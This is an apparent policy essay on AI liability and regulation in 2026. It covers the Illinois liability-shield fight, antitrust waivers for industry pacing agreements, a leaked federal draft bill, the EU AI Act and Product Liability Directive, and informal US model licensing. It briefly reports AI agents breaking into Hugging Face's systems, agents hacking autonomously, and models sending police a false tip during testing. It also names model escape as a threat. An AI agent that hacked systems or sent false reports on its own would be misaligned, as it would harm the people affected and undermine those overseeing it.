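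The shield could have made a developer owe less for a deadlier accident. Suppose an AI agent carelessly causes deaths in a way the bill covers, and courts value each death at $10 million. If there were no other serious injuries, the developer could owe $990 million for 99 deaths but would owe nothing for 100. A safeguard that reduced the expected toll of an accident from 150 deaths to 50 would raise the developer's damages from zero to $500 million. Hugging Face could still have sued over the July break-in, because its losses were far too small for the shield to apply.

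OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer argued that inconsistent state requirements create friction without improving safety much, and that state laws work best if they lead toward a federal system. A spokesperson said the company supported approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said transparency laws should keep companies accountable. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 people, and made developers liable if a model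 caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that companies in highly dangerous activities usually have to pay for harm whatever their state of mind, so the bill set a very low standard by protecting all but reckless or intentional conduct. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement. The advocacy group Secure AI Project said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, although an opponent of the bill chose the question. By mid-April, Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief from liability.

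Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (Dougherty 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the Daily Herald reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws, neither of which shields developers from damages. SB 315 also adds protections for whistleblowers and the first state requirement for independent audits, which developers must have every year. OpenAI failed to get the shield and then supported a law with stricter duties than SB 3444 would have imposed.

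### Did the companies ask for an exemption from liability?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and more capable agents could do catastrophic damage if they behaved like the group that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators for AI companies. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to negotiate with authoritarian states. Altman supported the plan and told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to have governments put guardrails around the technology (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

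Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that Congress should refuse. He said developers would be safest if they were liable for what they built, and warned that regulatory capture by the large labs would stop innovation (Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he told CNBC that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

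Amodei had instead asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", in a passage that begins "For antitrust reasons" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Competitors who agree to slow their products down may be breaking the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. An antitrust waiver is literally an exemption from liability, since it would block claims that such an agreement had raised prices or made products worse. It would not stop Hugging Face from suing over a break-in or a family from suing over a death.

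The companies faced a real antitrust risk, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned about in June. Earlier in the year, senators had sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs want triple damages and cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

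OpenAI did not ask for the waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or new laws. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI did not currently think a waiver was necessary.

| Company | Request in 2026 | Would it limit damages for harm from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 3444, April | Yes, for the largest harms |
| Anthropic | SB 3261, April | No, it would add liability for harm to children |
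| Anthropic | Antitrust waiver, September | No |
| OpenAI | Government guardrails without waiting for a waiver, September | No |

Bessent was therefore wrong about Amodei's proposal. He would have been right about OpenAI in April, but by September that bid had failed.

People had other reasons to distrust the antitrust request. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had said in August that the pacing he preferred would hold back only the best models and let others catch up. In September he wrote that coordination would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing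 commercial advantage". Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on whether the companies behind them have to slow down too. The government could reduce the risk of a cartel by approving each agreement in advance and publishing it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to make safety cooperation possible.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. He had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*). In September he wrote that if companies called a technology deadly but demanded their preferred rules before slowing it down, they would seem to be blackmailing the public.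 Amodei's general answer to the charge of capture is that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

Sacks and Bessent's position is consistent only if existing liability law covers the harm, and it may not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, points out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show for an agent acting on its own. The CLAIM Act draft and the Hawley-Murphy bill would close part of that gap, but they are also new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing, a White House task force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately or face consequences. The task force imposed this reporting duty without defining an incident, setting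 a deadline or specifying the consequences.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published a confidential Anthropic draft of a federal bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would displace state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

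Outside evaluators would check the models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. They would only have to register, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. The Gujarat experiment supports this concern, because auditors there reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, which they said made dangerous models easier to block. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite its preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough".

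The draft would have replaced the Illinois audits that Anthropic had supported earlier in the year with a federal system whose auditors needed no licence. The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic, too, asks for weaker rules in private than its public statements suggest. Anthropic then went further in public. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators.

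### Do companies prefer whichever tool is weaker?

A cynical explanation of this history is that AI companies support whichever tool threatens them less at the time. The table compares this explanation with what the companies did.

| Position | Situation at the time | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks for licensing, 2023 | No licensing bill was close to passing | Yes |
| OpenAI prefers federal rules to SB 1047, 2024 | No federal rules were in prospect | Yes |
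| Anthropic prefers penalties after harm in SB 1047, 2024 | The bill would have allowed enforcement before harm | Yes |
| OpenAI backs SB 3444, 2026 | Publication duties would have replaced large damages | Yes |
| Anthropic opposes SB 3444, 2026 | The shield would have protected Anthropic too | No |
| Both back SB 315, 2026 | The audits were likely to become law, and liability remained | No |

The hypothesis fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, but most of these choices required the companies to give up little. A company loses nothing by asking for a law that Congress won't pass, or by opposing a shield that its own sponsor expects to drop, especially if it markets itself as careful. Support for SB 315 is better evidence against the hypothesis, since both companies will have to pay for the audits. Even that support may have been a concession, because a bill that was going to pass anyway could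 have become stricter if they had fought it.

The companies' stated reasons could also explain nearly everything in the table. A developer that sincerely wants uniform national rules would oppose state bills and support federal ones, but so would one trying to delay regulation. Internal emails could show which motive a company has, and so could a choice that costs it a lot of money. If the new Congress brings a licensing bill to a vote in 2027 and leaves victims' right to sue intact, OpenAI will have to decide whether it still wants the licensing Altman asked for in 2023.

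## Europe's rules and America's lawsuits

AI law in December 2026 only partly fits the common view that European officials regulate products before they can hurt anyone, while Americans sue after someone is hurt. The European Union has delayed some of its safety rules and is about to make software companies easier to sue. The US government, which officially rejects licensing, held back the newest models of two companies during the summer.

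### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies directly in every member country. It sorts AI systems into four classes by use. The examples below come mostly from the European Commission's *AI Act*, and the dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

| Risk class | Examples | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, apps that fake nude images of real people | Ban | February 2025, or December 2026 for the fake nudes |
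| High | Sorting job applications, credit scoring, surgical robots | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots | Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | None | – |

For most uses on the high-risk list, the company assesses its own system and declares that it complies, rather than obtaining a license. Outside bodies mainly check AI in products that already needed their approval, such as medical devices.

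General-purpose models have separate rules. Every developer must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model. The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it.

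The EU began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states approved it in June 2026. It gave companies 16 more months for uses such as hiring and 12 more for AI inside regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's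 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. The delay also partly supports Weil's objection to regulation, since legislators wrote the duties before anyone had worked out how companies should meet them.

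The same amendment added the ban on AI that makes fake nudes or child abuse material. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A regulator applying that test has to answer nearly the same question as a jury in a negligence case.

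### Two directives on liability

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under their own country's fault rules. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The victim would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

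Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it on 22 October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. That would matter for a case like the July break-in, because the AI Act mostly leaves out research and testing before a product reaches the market. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

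The other directive, the new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), survived. It counts software as a product, even if users get it free. It covers products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so older versions of a chatbot stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them substantially.

Liability is strict. The victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several rules make the proof easier:

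- **Disclosure:** once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, the company must hand over relevant evidence. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect:** the court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
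- **Presumed causation:** if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Complex products:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Presuming a defect when a product violates a safety rule works much like negligence per se, and it lets plaintiffs use violations of the AI Act in private lawsuits. Presuming a defect when a product obviously malfunctions resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt.

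The directive has wide gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money.

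A company is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could cover many AI defects, because developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it. But the test covers the whole time the company controls the software, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers cannot rely on what scientists knew at the release date. Following official rules is a defence only if the rules caused the defect, and no contract can remove the victim's rights. Claims normally expire after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

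Each country has to pass its own law to implement the directive. Germany's will cover apps and AI from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria's law is in force, a victim there cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, although judges must interpret existing Austrian law in line with it as far as they can.

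### Adversarial legalism

The political scientist Robert Kagan calls the American alternative "adversarial legalism" in his 2001 book of that name. In his account, Americans expect government to protect them from harm but distrust strong central authority, so they leave much of the enforcement, and some of the policymaking, to private parties and their lawyers in court. He calls the European style "bureaucratic legalism": officials apply formal rules from above, and judges control more of each case.

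Class actions, broad discovery, punitive damages, juries and contingency fees help American lawsuits work as a kind of regulation. Juries make it hard for a company to predict what an injury will cost. Under a contingency fee, the victim's lawyer takes a share of the award, often about a third, and gets nothing if the case fails.

Contingency fees give American lawyers a reason to look for cases, and so to help enforce the law. If a suit costs $200,000 to bring and has a 30% chance of winning $3 million, a lawyer who takes a third has an expected fee of $300,000 and will probably take the case, even if the client has no savings. Many European countries restrict contingency fees and make the loser pay much of the winner's costs, so a client without insurance may not dare to sue over the same injury.

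Kagan admires the access this system gives to people without power, but he thinks it is slow, expensive and unpredictable. AI companies already face that unpredictability. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball also reports that an advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, under California's computer crime law. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. The incident has therefore led to private litigation even though Hugging Face decided not to sue. In Europe, that decision might have prevented it.

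### Licensing without a licence

The United States also has safety rules, including the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the National Security Agency to decide, after classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences.

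Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A public service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Americans lost access to the models too. Access returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It launched the model broadly after the administration gave what Axios called the green light.

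Conner calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He set out the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but argues that other developers can hardly treat the government's requests as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The agreement crosses party lines. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration, had predicted an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed the order, and thought the events of June proved the prediction right (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

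Just Security, a legal forum, had argued that the president could not lawfully create a licence without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. Export law gave the Commerce Department a different route. Two interventions in a month are weak evidence of a lasting system, but Conner is right about the incentive, and an informal licence lacks the published criteria, deadline and appeal that a licensing statute would normally include. The administration had still not published its review framework in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Large companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that this is unfair to smaller competitors.

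In September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Courts might provide one, since an attorney general could argue that a broken promise is a deceptive business practice. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

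The US government stopped the release of a frontier model in June 2026. The EU's AI Office did not get the power to do so until August, under a published law and subject to review by the EU's courts.

### Is Europe more cautious?

James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested whether Europe is generally more cautious than the United States. They listed nearly 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and scored which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but for most risks the relative strictness did not change.

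*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book that Wiener edited with Hammitt and others, adds case studies. Europe was more cautious about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about fine particles in the air and blood donations that might spread mad cow disease. The random sample counts a trivial risk as much as a grave one, and it measures the strictness of rules rather than lawsuits or safety. It also ends long before modern AI. Still, the evidence is a good reason to compare the rules for each danger separately instead of assuming that one side is stricter about everything.

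### One injury under both systems

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot, released in January 2027, tells a woman that she can safely combine two medicines. She follows the advice and suffers permanent kidney damage. The table shows what would happen if she lived in Germany or in California.

| Stage | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Label the chatbot as AI, document the model, assess large-scale risks | Publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks |
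| What she must prove | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | A defect or carelessness, damage and causation |
| Evidence from the company | What the court finds necessary and proportionate | Almost anything relevant |
| Who decides | Judges | A jury, or a private arbitrator if the terms of use bind her |
| Legal costs | The loser pays most of them | Her lawyer takes a share of the award |
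| Remedy | Her losses and usually a modest sum for pain | Her losses, a sum for pain that the jury chooses, and possibly punitive damages |

Neither system would have checked the chatbot's medical advice before release. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the labelling duty has applied in Europe since August despite the wider delay. But knowing that she was talking to a machine wouldn't tell her that the advice was wrong. A chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for medical purposes is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and probably doesn't need FDA approval in America. In both Europe and America, the duties for the most powerful models concern disasters.

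In Germany she would have a fairly clear claim. Dangerous advice on a common question might count as an obvious malfunction, and if it didn't, she could argue that the model was too complex for her to prove the defect. In California the company could dispute whether a chatbot's answer is a product at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the design of Character.AI's app go ahead, but other courts don't have to follow that decision. If her claim survived that challenge, her lawyers could search the company's files for earlier complaints about medical advice. To win punitive damages, she would need clear evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

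Either system could put more pressure on the company, depending on how often victims sue, how often they win, and how much they receive. Suppose German victims win 60% of their cases and receive 300,000 on average, while Californians win 35% and receive 1.2 million. A suit then costs the company an average of 180,000 in Germany and 420,000 in California. If one in five German victims sues, but only one in ten Californians does because of arbitration clauses, the average cost per injury is 36,000 in Germany and 42,000 in California. These figures are invented, and nobody has the real ones.

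If an AI agent had wasted her savings instead, she would have little recourse in either place. The directive excludes purely financial losses, and California's economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for them, so she would depend mainly on her contract. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

### Which approach makes AI safer?

Comparing the laws can reveal gaps like these, but not which system prevents more harm. Kagan and Lee Axelrad tried to answer that question for other industries by studying multinational companies that did similar work in the United States and abroad. They found that American rules and lawsuits usually cost the companies more without consistently protecting the public better.

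That method suits factories, because a company can run a clean plant in Rotterdam and a dirty one in Ohio. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it in both Europe and America. Any safeguard it adds to the model, whether to satisfy the AI Office or for fear of a California jury, protects people in both places. Equal accident rates would therefore not prove that the two systems work equally well, since one of them could be the reason for all the safeguards. An accident during testing can also start in one legal system and hurt people in the other.

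Researchers could learn more from features that differ by region, such as age checks or limits on what an agent may buy. If a company introduced one of these in Europe a year before it did in the United States, researchers could compare injuries per user in the two places during that year. This would test safeguards against everyday harm but not against catastrophes, which are too rare to compare this way. Judging the new directive will also take years, because it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and victims have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.
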